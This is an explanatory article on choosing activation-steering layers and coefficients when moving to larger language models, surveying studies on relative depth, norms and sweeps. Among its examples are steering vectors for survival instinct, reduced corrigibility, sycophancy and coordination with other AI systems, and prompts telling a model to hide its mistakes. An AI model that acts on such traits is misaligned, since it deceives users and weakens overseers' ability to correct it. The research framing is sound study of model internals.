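# Choosing steering layers and coefficients when moving to larger language models

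## What are a steering layer and a steering coefficient, and what changes in a larger model?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. The user picks a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with some behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering people, and adds a vector along that direction as the model generates text. The steering layer is the layer where the user adds the vector, and the steering coefficient is the number that scales it.

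Researchers have mostly tuned steering layers and coefficients on models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found usable settings for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but cautioned that larger models may not show the same structure. Open models now have up to 2.4 trillion parameters. Transferring a layer and a coefficient to one of these models makes sense only if it is clear what the two numbers measure, and published work uses at least three different units for the coefficient.

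### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, h. The model's width, d, is the number of coordinates in h, and its depth, L, is the number of layers. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back to h, so the stream after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

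A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. In most current models neither part reads h as it stands. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, lists "pre-normalization" among the design choices, and a diagram of the same family in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) puts one rescaling step in front of attention and another in front of the feed-forward network:

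h ← h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h))

The norm of a vector, ‖h‖, is its ordinary Euclidean length: square the coordinates, add them up, take the root. RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals ‖h‖/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

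RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖

where ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate. The length of h has dropped out. Some real numbers help here. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, a method for shortening the reasoning of language models, found that the stream after layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B has a norm of about 900. That model is 2,048 wide, and √2,048 is about 45. So the next layer receives a vector of length 45 (before the gains), and it would receive exactly the same vector if the stream were twice as long.

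The layers respond to the direction of h, so a steering vector affects them to the extent that it turns h. A vector of a given length turns h much further when h is short than when it is long. This causes most of the trouble with coefficients in larger models.

### The steering vector and the rule for adding it

The usual way to find a direction is to run the model on two sets of examples. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. They take a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, record the activations at one layer, average over each set, and subtract:

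v = μ₊ − μ₋

This v is the difference of means. Raj builds it from pairs that give the same question two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing the opposite, and reads the stream at the answer. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages. Raj used 900 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 204 for corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown). Each layer has its own v.

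Steering then replaces h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. Because later layers only add to the stream, the vector travels onward with it and every remaining layer reads the altered sum.

Raising α strengthens the behaviour only up to a point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer, then checked their predictions on eleven language models. As α rises, the probability of most next words climbs to a peak and then falls. Words that belong to the target concept peak later than the rest, which leaves a range of α where the model favours the concept and can still write varied text. Past that range, the probability collapses onto a few tokens. The peaks also occur at different values of α for different prompts, so even within one model the best coefficient is something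 of an average. Vitenko reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B fell into loops when a steering vector twice the stream's own length was added at paragraph breaks, and that 39% of its attempts at competition problems hit the length limit.

The layer has a simpler unit, relative depth (ℓ/L), which is its position as a fraction of the total number of layers. Layer 20 of 28 is at 0.71. Counting conventions vary a little. Raj numbers the layers from zero and divides by L − 1, which puts layer 20 at 0.74, and Vitenko notes that the original code of another method, SEAL, edits one layer earlier than the VERS experiments do. This rarely matters much, because an error of one layer is 3.6% of the depth in a 28-layer model and about 1% in a 94-layer one. Still, a reader copying a published layer should check whether the count starts at zero and whether the vector is added before or after the layer.

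### What the coefficient counts

Coefficients are harder to read, because authors scale v differently before they multiply it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave v at its natural length, so a coefficient of 1 moves the stream by exactly the gap between the two averages. This gap is wider for some behaviours than for others, and it changes from layer to layer. Raj partly corrects for this by rescaling the seven behaviour vectors at a layer to their average length. A coefficient of 1 then moves the stream equally far for refusal and for sycophancy, provided the layer is the same.

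Other authors first scale v to length 1, so that α is the distance moved. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Their vector points towards reflection, which means stopping to re-check earlier steps, and they add it at layer 20 of 28 with α = −100. With the working capped at 4,096 tokens, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 60.8% to 78.4%.

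Vitenko also starts from a vector of length 1, here N, but multiplies it by the current length of the stream:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

The coefficient is now a fraction of ‖h‖. In Qwen3-1.7B, α was 1, again at layer 20 of 28 and again to reduce re-checking. N comes from edited text descriptions of the activations instead of a difference of means, which doesn't affect the units. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy.

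The two small reasoning models have 28 layers each and are steered at the same layer number with nearly the same aim, but their coefficients are −100 and 1. The coefficient of −100 moves the stream by 100 units, while α = 1 on a stream of length 900 moves it by about 900. These distances alone don't show which model was pushed harder, since 100 units is a large shift for a stream of length 200 and a modest one for a stream of length 900. The signs differ only because Zhuang and colleagues subtract a vector that points toward reflection, while Vitenko adds a vector, N, that points toward carrying on with the solution.

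The same steering vector can have different coefficients depending on how it is scaled. SEAL's vector is the difference between the model's activations when it reflects and when it calculates. Zhuang and colleagues, who build on SEAL, scale this vector to length 1. Vitenko, comparing SEAL with VERS on Qwen3-1.7B, added the vector at its original size, at 1.5 times that size, and as a unit vector multiplied by 0.5 of the stream's length. These settings saved 16.4%, 18.6% and 19.5% of tokens, respectively. The last setting had the smallest coefficient and saved the most tokens, but it also used a different schedule, in which steering started only after the first 256 tokens.

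The quantity that allows a comparison is the relative strength, η, the length of what goes in divided by the length of what is already there:

η = |α|‖v‖/‖h‖

Here v is the vector that α multiplies, after any scaling. Raj computes η using the average norm of the unsteered stream at that layer, and states that raw α is not comparable across layers or models. In Vitenko's convention, η equals α. If v is perpendicular to h, steering rotates the stream by arctan(η), which is about 6 degrees at η = 0.1, 11 degrees at 0.2 and 45 degrees at 1. For α = −100 and a unit vector, η is 0.11 if the stream's norm is 900 and 0.5 if it is 200. Converting the paper's coefficient to η therefore requires measuring that norm in the model.

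Two interventions with the same η can still steer different fractions of tokens. Raj steers every token of the answer, while Vitenko steers only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3 to 5% of tokens. This may be part of the reason Vitenko's model stays coherent with a steering vector whose norm equals that of the residual stream.

### The operating point and the sweep

The layer and the coefficient together make up the operating point. They need to be chosen together because the lengths of v and h both change with the layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer may have no effect or do damage at another.

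The standard way to find an operating point is a sweep, which means trying many combinations of layer and coefficient and measuring each. Raj first steered at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1 to find the layer where the two produced the most different behaviour. Raj then tried eight nonzero coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at the nine layers around it, and used the results to choose the final layer. With the layer fixed, Raj measured how each coefficient affected three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the coefficient that changed behaviour most without lowering performance on those tests by more than a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Finally, Raj scored this operating point, without further adjustment, on examples that had not been used to choose it.

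For a 32-layer model, the first pass needs 64 settings for each behaviour and the second needs 72. For a 94-layer model, the first pass alone would need 188, and each would take far more compute to test. This is the practical reason for wanting to reuse a layer and a coefficient from a smaller model.

### What changes in a larger model

Three things relevant to steering can change with model size: the number of layers, the width, and the length of the activations. The first two are public, and the table below lists them. The figures for Llama 2 7B come from Raj, and those for Qwen3-1.7B come from its configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The figures for Llama 2 70B Chat come from the configuration of a compressed copy on Hugging Face that keeps the original's dimensions. The 8B and 30B rows follow *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive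 API Access* (2026), and the last row follows Hugging Face's model card, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the depth of the 235B model but not its width, which is marked with a dash.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers (L) | Width (d) | Layer nearest relative depth 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 28 | 2,048 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 32 | 4,096 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 36 | 4,096 | 26 |
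| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 48 | 2,048 | 34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 80 | 8,192 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 94 | – | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 60 | 4,096 | 43 |

The parameter count of an ordinary ("dense") transformer grows roughly with L·d², where L is the depth and d is the width. The two Llama models fit this pattern. Going from 7B to 70B multiplies the depth by 2.5 and the width by 2, which gives 2.5 × 2² = 10 times as many parameters.

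The models with an "A" in their names don't follow this pattern. They are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many feed-forward networks but runs only a few of them for each token (8 of 128 in Qwen3), and the number after the "A" is how many billion parameters the model uses per token. Adding experts adds parameters without widening the stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times the parameters of Qwen3-1.7B but the same width, and the 397-billion model is no wider than Llama 2 7B. The steering rule carries over unchanged, because each layer combines the experts' outputs before adding them to the stream, and Vitenko adds the vector after that point.

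Depth doesn't reliably increase with model size either. Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, while its 7-billion-parameter model has 28. vLLM's deployment guide *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* lists 92 layers for that 2.4-trillion-parameter model, two fewer than a model a tenth its size. Because models can grow in different ways, a rule for moving settings has to start from the actual L and d.

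A layer number doesn't carry over to a model with a different number of layers. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen3-1.7B but 21% of the way through Qwen3-235B-A22B. The obvious fix is to keep the relative depth the same, as in the table's last column, and Vitenko used this method to pick layers 26, 34 and 67 in the three larger Qwen3 models. The method assumes that a behaviour takes shape at the same relative depth in each model, and the arithmetic is not evidence for that.

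A steering vector with 2,048 coordinates can't be added to a stream with 4,096, so the user has to compute a new difference of means in the larger model or, as Vitenko did, fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. This is necessary even when the two models have the same width, because nothing makes separately trained models use their coordinates in the same way.

The old coefficient stops working in a larger model because the length of the activations changes, and no configuration file lists that length. Width alone would lengthen the stream. If a typical coordinate keeps its size, ‖h‖ grows with √d, or by a factor of 1.41 between the two Llama models. Extra layers also add terms to the sum, but how much they lengthen the stream has to be measured. If the stream doubles from 900 to 1,800, a coefficient of 100 on a unit vector drops from η = 0.11 to 0.056, and it rotates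 the stream by about 3 degrees instead of 6. Setting the coefficient in units of ‖h‖ would hold η constant, but the larger model might still respond differently to the same η.

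## Does the best layer stay at the same relative depth as models grow?

Within one model family, the best layer stays at roughly the same relative depth, though it can shift by about a tenth of the network. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) puts the best layer at 0.47 of the depth in Llama 3 8B and at 0.36 in Llama 3 70B. Differences between families can be larger. Raj selected layers at 0.35 to 0.52 of the depth in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and at 0.63 to 0.70 in a fourth, Qwen2.5 7B.

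Here, a family is a set of models that one developer built to a common design at several sizes. Comparing models within a family keeps most things other than size the same. A small Llama and a large Qwen differ in size, design and training data, so any of these could explain a difference in their best layers.

### Converting a layer number

To keep the relative depth the same, multiply the layer number by the ratio of the two depths:

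ℓ′ = ℓ · L′/L

Here ℓ and L belong to the smaller model, and ℓ′ and L′ to the larger one. Layer 13 makes a good example, because Raj selected it in 15 of 21 cases across three 32-layer models. Its relative depth is 13/32, or 0.41. In an 80-layer model it maps to 13 × 80/32 = 32.5, so the user would steer at layer 32 or 33. (Counting from zero and dividing by L − 1, as Raj does, gives 33.1.)

Reusing layer 13 in the 80-layer model would put the vector at 13/80 = 0.16 of the depth, about the same relative depth as layer 5 in the smaller model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B at each of its 80 layers, one at a time, and found weak effects in the earliest and latest layers. Their best layers were 26 to 32, which is close to the converted layer number and far from 13.

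The conversion also enlarges any error in the starting layer, because one layer in a 32-layer model becomes 2.5 layers in an 80-layer model. Raj's selections for Llama 3.1 8B range from layer 12 to layer 16, depending on the behaviour, and convert to layers 30 to 40.

### One family at several sizes

The Llama 3 comparison is the most direct test of the rule, because it used the same procedure on both sizes. The procedure was contrastive activation addition, which steers with a difference of means over pairs of examples, and it swept both layers and strengths. Layer 15 of 32 worked best in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model, so the best layer number grew by a factor of 1.9. The 70B model has 2.5 times as many layers, so the rule would put its best layer at 37.5, which is 8 or 9 layers too deep.

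A search like Raj's, over nine layers around a starting guess, would cover layers 33 to 41 if it started at layer 37, so it would miss layer 29.

Llama 2 fits the rule of constant relative depth better. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that steering for refusal works best near 0.4 of the layer count in the 7B, 13B and 70B models. In the 70B model, that is layer 32, only three layers from the best layer in Llama 3 70B.

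The two results nearly agree about the large models and disagree mostly about the small ones. Other searches show the same pattern. In the Llama 3 generation, the layers found by search fall between 26 and 32 for the 70B models and between 12 and 16 for the 8B models. The same relative depth as layers 12 to 16 would be layers 30 to 40 in a 70B model. That range overlaps the 70B results only from 30 to 32, and most of the layers found in the 70B models are earlier than the 8B results would predict. This could mean that the best relative depth shrinks a little as Llama models grow. But the searches used different behaviours and different releases of Llama 3, and only one of them tested both sizes, so very few data points support the trend.

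In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) chose a relative depth of 0.8 for every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, their only options were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so 0.8 was the deepest they could choose, and a drift of the size seen in Llama 3 could easily go unnoticed.

### Several families at one size

Raj's experiment rules out size as an explanation because the models it compares are all about the same size. Raj ran the same search, with the same examples, on the chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The search covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (favouring the model's own continued operation), myopic reward (favouring an immediate reward over a larger later one) and coordination with other AI systems.

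For each behaviour, every validation question had two possible answers, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it. Raj computed the model's probability of the matching answer, counting only those two options, and averaged it over the questions. After a first pass over every layer, Raj ran a second pass on nine layers, added together the largest gain in each direction at each layer, and selected the layer with the highest total.

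In Llama 2, the search ended at layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five behaviours. In Mistral, it ended at layer 15 for survival instinct and layer 13 for the other six. The layers were more spread out in Llama 3.1, with layer 12 for myopic reward, 14 for corrigibility, 16 for sycophancy and 13 for the other four. All three models have 32 layers, and their averages over the seven behaviours differ by less than one layer.

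Qwen2.5 7B has only 28 layers, but its best layers come later than layer 13, the best layer in the 32-layer models. Raj selected layer 17 for AI coordination, 19 for survival instinct and 18 for the other five behaviors. Keeping the same relative depth as layer 13 of a 32-layer model would have given layer 11. The distance from the output isn't constant either, since 9 layers follow layer 18 in Qwen2.5 and 18 layers follow layer 13 in the 32-layer models.

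The effects at these layers held up on new questions. Across the 109 distinct combinations of layer and nonzero coefficient that Raj kept, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. This shows that the selected settings work, but not that a neighbouring layer would have done worse on the test questions, because Raj didn't compare layers again on them.

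The search method affects what "best" means here. The first pass used the same α at every layer, although one unit of α is a stronger intervention at some layers than at others. The second pass partly corrected for this by trying more coefficients, but only within the nine-layer window. Raj also chose the layer on behaviour alone, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect on behaviour and much less damage to general ability would not have been chosen.

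Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran a coarser search on some of the same models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, trying every second layer at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. They steered towards personas such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. The best layer was 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

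For Llama 3.1 8B, this agrees with Raj's range. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is 3 to 5 layers earlier than Raj's (0.11 to 0.18 of the depth). Bigelow and colleagues used different questions and compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, and either could matter. Skipping alternate layers can't account for the whole gap. The gap is at least as large as the shift between Llama 3 8B and 70B, which is a good reason to distrust size comparisons that take the small model from one study and the large model from another.

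In every study here that searched both Llama and Qwen with one method, the best layer was relatively deeper in Qwen. Raj found an average relative depth of 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B and about 0.4 for the two Llama models. Bigelow and colleagues found 0.50 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B. Herbster and colleagues found 0.50 for Qwen3.6-27B (layer 32 of 64) and 0.33 to 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. They concluded that a layer chosen on one architecture can't be transferred to another and that each new model needs its own sweep.

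### One model and several behaviours

Raj's results give little support to the idea that each behaviour has its own best depth, which would make a layer tuned for sycophancy a poor guide for honesty. Survival instinct has the earliest best layer of the seven behaviours in Llama 2 and the latest in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. Sycophancy has the latest in Llama 3.1 and a fairly early one in Llama 2. The best layer does vary by 2 to 4 layers between behaviours within each model, but the order in one model doesn't help predict the order in the next.

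Herbster and colleagues asked a similar question about Llama 3.3 70B, but judged whole responses instead of choices between two answers. They gave the model system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be cold towards people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. The researchers kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with at least 90% of the coherence of a normally prompted model.

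With a fixed coefficient, the best layer was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. Honesty rose from 24 to 75 and compassion from 25 to 78. Herbster and colleagues also checked the layers without the judge, by comparing steered responses with those of a normally prompted model. Similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion. In Qwen3.6-27B, layer 32 was best for both traits.

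Changing which tokens are steered can move the best layer as much as changing the trait does. For compassion, two methods that skip tokens already on the right side of a threshold worked best at layer 29 when they could steer any token, and at layer 32 when they could steer only tokens the model generated.

Work on the Assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model plays by default, uses a deeper layer of the same model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in character, using roles from a list of 275, such as a bard or a ghost. At every layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation over these roles from the average in the default role. They then steered each model along its direction at a middle layer. Steering slightly away from the Assistant made the models more likely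 to take on another character, and steering further away could produce mystical or theatrical speech.

A middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B is about layer 40, which is 8 to 14 layers deeper than the best layers for honesty and compassion. Lu and colleagues chose the layer by its position, and steering at layer 30 might have a larger effect, so their result isn't evidence that personas are represented deeper than honesty. It does show that a layer at half depth is usable in three model families at 27 to 70 billion parameters.

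*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) used layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B because it gave better results than layer 50.

The table lists these layers, with each layer number divided by L, so its figures for Raj are slightly lower than the ones Raj gives.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layer | ℓ/L | Behaviour | How the layer was chosen | Source |
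|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 7–70 | – | near 0.4 | Refusal | Searched, all layers | Ali and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 11–13 of 32 | 0.34–0.41 | Seven behaviours | Searched, all layers | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 12–16 of 32 | 0.38–0.50 | Seven behaviours | Searched, all layers | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Personas | Searched, every second layer | Bigelow and colleagues |
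| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | Several behaviours | Searched | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 29 of 80 | 0.36 | Several behaviours | Searched | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 26 of 80 | 0.33 | Honesty | Searched, all layers | Herbster and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 29–32 of 80 | 0.36–0.40 | Compassion | Searched, all layers | Herbster and colleagues |
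| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | Off-topic concepts | Preferred to layer 50 | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | middle | about 0.5 | Assistant persona | Set by position | Lu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 13–15 of 32 | 0.41–0.47 | Seven behaviours | Searched, all layers | Raj |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | Personas | Searched, every second layer | Bigelow and colleagues |
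| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | middle | about 0.5 | Assistant persona | Set by position | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 17–19 of 28 | 0.61–0.68 | Seven behaviours | Searched, all layers | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | Personas | Searched, every second layer | Bigelow and colleagues |
| Qwen3, five sizes | 0.6–14 | – | 0.8 | Single concepts | Searched, three depths | Wu and colleagues |
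| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 32 of 64 | 0.50 | Honesty and compassion | Searched, all layers | Herbster and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | middle | about 0.5 | Assistant persona | Set by position | Lu and colleagues |

### Do single words favour late layers?

The row at 0.8 differs from the rest of the table, and it is also the only row where the researchers scored the probability of the steered concept's own words, such as "Paris" against "Tokyo". That scoring method may explain the difference. The last layers sit just before the step that turns the residual stream into word probabilities, so adding a vector for Paris there can raise the probability of "Paris" almost directly. Honesty doesn't correspond to a particular word, so a vector meant to change whether a model admits a mistake has to be added early enough to influence what later layers compute.

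Herbster and colleagues found that activations from honest and dishonest responses in Llama 3.3 70B are still far apart at layers 48 and 64, but steering at late layers restores little honesty. Being able to read a trait from a layer is therefore weak evidence that adding a vector there will change the trait.

Raj's experiment rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which only the length of the scored output matters. Each score comes from the probabilities of two answer options at a single point in the text, which is close to scoring a single word. Three of the four models still had their best layers near the middle. If the explanation is right, the vector's content must matter too.

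The content of the vector alone doesn't determine whether late layers work better either. McKenzie and colleagues steered with concepts such as culinary terms, which are close to a set of words, but they judged whole responses and still preferred layer 33 of 80 to layer 50. So late layers have the advantage only when the vector represents a concept and the score is the probability of that concept's words, and the evidence for that case comes from a single study.

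Model family could also explain the pattern. The 0.8 figure comes from Qwen3 models, Raj found late layers for ordinary behaviours in Qwen2.5, and Vitenko shortened reasoning by steering Qwen models at layers near 0.7. A fair test would take one Llama model and one Qwen model, steer each at every layer with both a concept vector and a behaviour vector, and score both vectors in both ways. Until someone does this, it is plausible that concepts are best steered in late layers and behaviours in middle ones, but differences between families could produce the same results.

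### How wide is the band of good layers?

All of these comparisons treat the best layer as a single point, but in practice the steering effect rises and falls over a range of layers. The wider that range, the weaker the evidence from a successful transfer that the best relative depth stays the same. If any layer between a quarter and three quarters of the depth worked about equally well, copying the relative depth would nearly always succeed, but so would picking a layer in that range at random.

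The available evidence suggests that steering with a fixed coefficient works only in a fairly narrow band of layers. Bigelow and colleagues report that it typically works in one layer or a few, with no clear effect elsewhere. They tested every other layer, so if layer 12 works and layers 10 and 14 don't, the band is less than four layers wide, or less than an eighth of a 32-layer model. However, they searched only at coefficients of −1 and 1, and stronger steering might have revealed an effect in more layers.

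Raj provides a check that holds the relative strength constant. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour and measured the change in another, for all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models. The coefficient at each layer was

α = 0.20 · r/m

where r is the average norm of the residual stream at that layer and m is the length of the steering vector. This fixes η at 0.20 everywhere. The average change was 3.6 percentage points at a relative depth of 0.42, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths.

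The nearest depths tested were 0.33 and 0.50, so in a 32-layer model, moving about three layers in either direction from layer 13 cut the effect by more than half. The effect therefore stays at or above half its peak across at most about six layers, less than a fifth of the depth. This measure is indirect because it concerns side effects on other behaviours and averages over all four models, including Qwen2.5, which peaks later. Still, uneven doses can't explain the drop.

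At 70 billion parameters, the deep edge of the band of usable layers may be very close to the best layer. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion with a fixed coefficient, layer 29 worked best, and beyond layer 30 the text lost much of its coherence at high coefficients. Layer 13 of a 32-layer model has the same relative depth as layer 32 or 33 of this model, which is past that edge. The edge may be partly due to steering strength, because a fixed α doesn't fix η. The two threshold methods worked over a wider range of layers and coefficients, so the width of the band also depends on how the vector is applied.

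If the band also takes up a sixth of the depth in a large model, it would run from about layer 22 to layer 36 in an 80-layer model with its peak at layer 29. Converting from layer 13 would give a layer inside that range, converting from layer 15 would give one just outside it, and the middle layer, 40, would be four layers too deep. No one has measured the band in enough large models to know whether it keeps this proportion.

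Steering every Llama model at 0.4 of its depth requires no smaller model and gives layer 32 in Llama 3 70B. That is 3 layers from the best one, whereas converting layer 15 from the 8B model misses by 8 or 9. The same rule does badly for Qwen, giving layer 26 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, where layer 32 was best for both traits.

Converting a layer from Qwen2.5 7B by relative depth works better from some starting layers than from others. Layer 14, from Bigelow and colleagues, converts to exactly 32, while layer 18, Raj's usual choice in the same model, converts to 41.

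## Why might the same relative depth do the same work in a deeper model?

Layers at the same relative depth would perform the same function if a deeper model carried out the same computation in more, smaller steps. Comparisons of shallow and deep models mostly support this, but they are weaker evidence about steering, because the layers where two models are most similar are not always the layers where adding a vector has the most effect.

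### Stretching or new stages

Suppose a developer moves from a 32-layer model to an 80-layer one. The larger model could spread the same computation over all 80 layers, so that each layer does about 40% as much as before. If so, the large model will have computed by layer 32 or 33 what the small one has computed by layer 13, and the developer should steer at the same relative depth.

The larger model could instead run the same stages as the smaller one and use its 48 extra layers for new stages that build on the results. Early layers would then match by number, so layer 13 in the smaller model would correspond to layer 13 in the larger one. Converting by relative depth would put the vector about 20 layers too late.

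Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the two pictures predict different activations. If extra layers add new stages, models of different depths should have similar activations at the same early layer numbers. If extra layers stretch the existing stages, each layer should change the residual stream less as the number of layers, L, grows. Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream in Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes. In the middle layers, the average angle shrank roughly as 1/L, as stretching predicts. The first and last layers turned the stream by similarly large angles in models of every depth.

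A few fixed layers at each end barely affect the conversion. If the first a layers and the last b layers do the same job in both models, and only the layers between them stretch, the matching layer is

ℓ′ = a + (ℓ − a)(L′ − a − b)/(L − a − b)

With a = b = 2, layer 13 of 32 maps to layer 31.9 in an 80-layer model, instead of 32.5. A longer fixed start changes the result more. With a = 8 and b = 0, layer 15 maps to layer 29, which matches the shift from Llama 3 8B to 70B exactly. That match comes from fitting one free parameter to one observation, so it isn't evidence that eight layers are fixed. The same value would put the best layer of Llama 2 70B near 23, but Ali and colleagues found it near 32. Still, under this formula, a mixture of the two pictures moves the best relative depth earlier in deeper models, as happened in Llama 3.

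### Which layers match?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the most direct test in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They paired each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5 1.5B with each of the 48 layers in Qwen2.5 14B and trained a separate linear map for each of the 1,344 pairs. Each map predicts the large model's activation from the small model's activation on the same text. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true activations, divided by the length of the true activation.

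The errors in predicting the 14B model's activations from the small model's were lowest along the diagonal, where the two layers have the same relative depth. This supports stretching, because if the 14B model used its extra layers for new computation, the small model's activations should predict only about 28 of the 14B model's 48 layers well. But the evidence is a visual pattern for one pair of models from one family, and it can't rule out a shift of a tenth of the depth, the size of the disagreement in the Llama 3 steering results.

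A change in what layers do partway through the network gives a second check. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. Negative similarity means the layer is erasing something already in the stream, and positive similarity means it is strengthening what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers switch from mostly erasing to strengthening around the middle. Skipping a layer after the switch has little effect on how the model processes later tokens, which suggests the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next word.

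Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located the same switch in four sizes of Qwen2.5. On the GSM8K word problems, it came at these layers in the chat-tuned models:

| Model | Layers | Layer of the switch | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 | 0.73 |

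The layer number at which the switch happens more than doubles, while the relative depth stays within 0.06. The choice of text affects where the switch happens more than model size does. On a test of everyday sentence completion, the switch came at a relative depth of 0.58 to 0.69.

The switch might also help explain why the best steering layers come later in Qwen than in Llama. Raj's best layers in Qwen2.5 7B were 17 to 19, and the switch in that model comes at layer 17 to 20, depending on the text. In the 70B models of the Llama 3 generation, the best layers come before the switch, which is near layer 40. If steering has to happen before the model starts refining its prediction, the best layer can come later in a model that switches later. This is a guess based on two model families, and the two groups of researchers located the switch in slightly different ways.

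Linear maps are harder to use across model families because the models split text into different tokens. Wolfram and Schein (2025) avoided this problem in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* by comparing neighbours. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, for each layer and each text, listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Two layers are alike if they produce the same lists. For one text, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 shared no neighbours with its own layer 10, but six with Gemma's layer 40.

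Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison for every pair among 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, layers near the diagonal were more alike than other layers (p < 0.005). But their definition of "near the diagonal" is broad when the two models differ greatly in depth. For models with 32 and 80 layers, it pairs layer 13 with every layer from 13 to 61, so the test does not distinguish matching by layer number from matching by relative depth. The better evidence for relative depth is that the most similar layers were at roughly proportional depths in all pairs.

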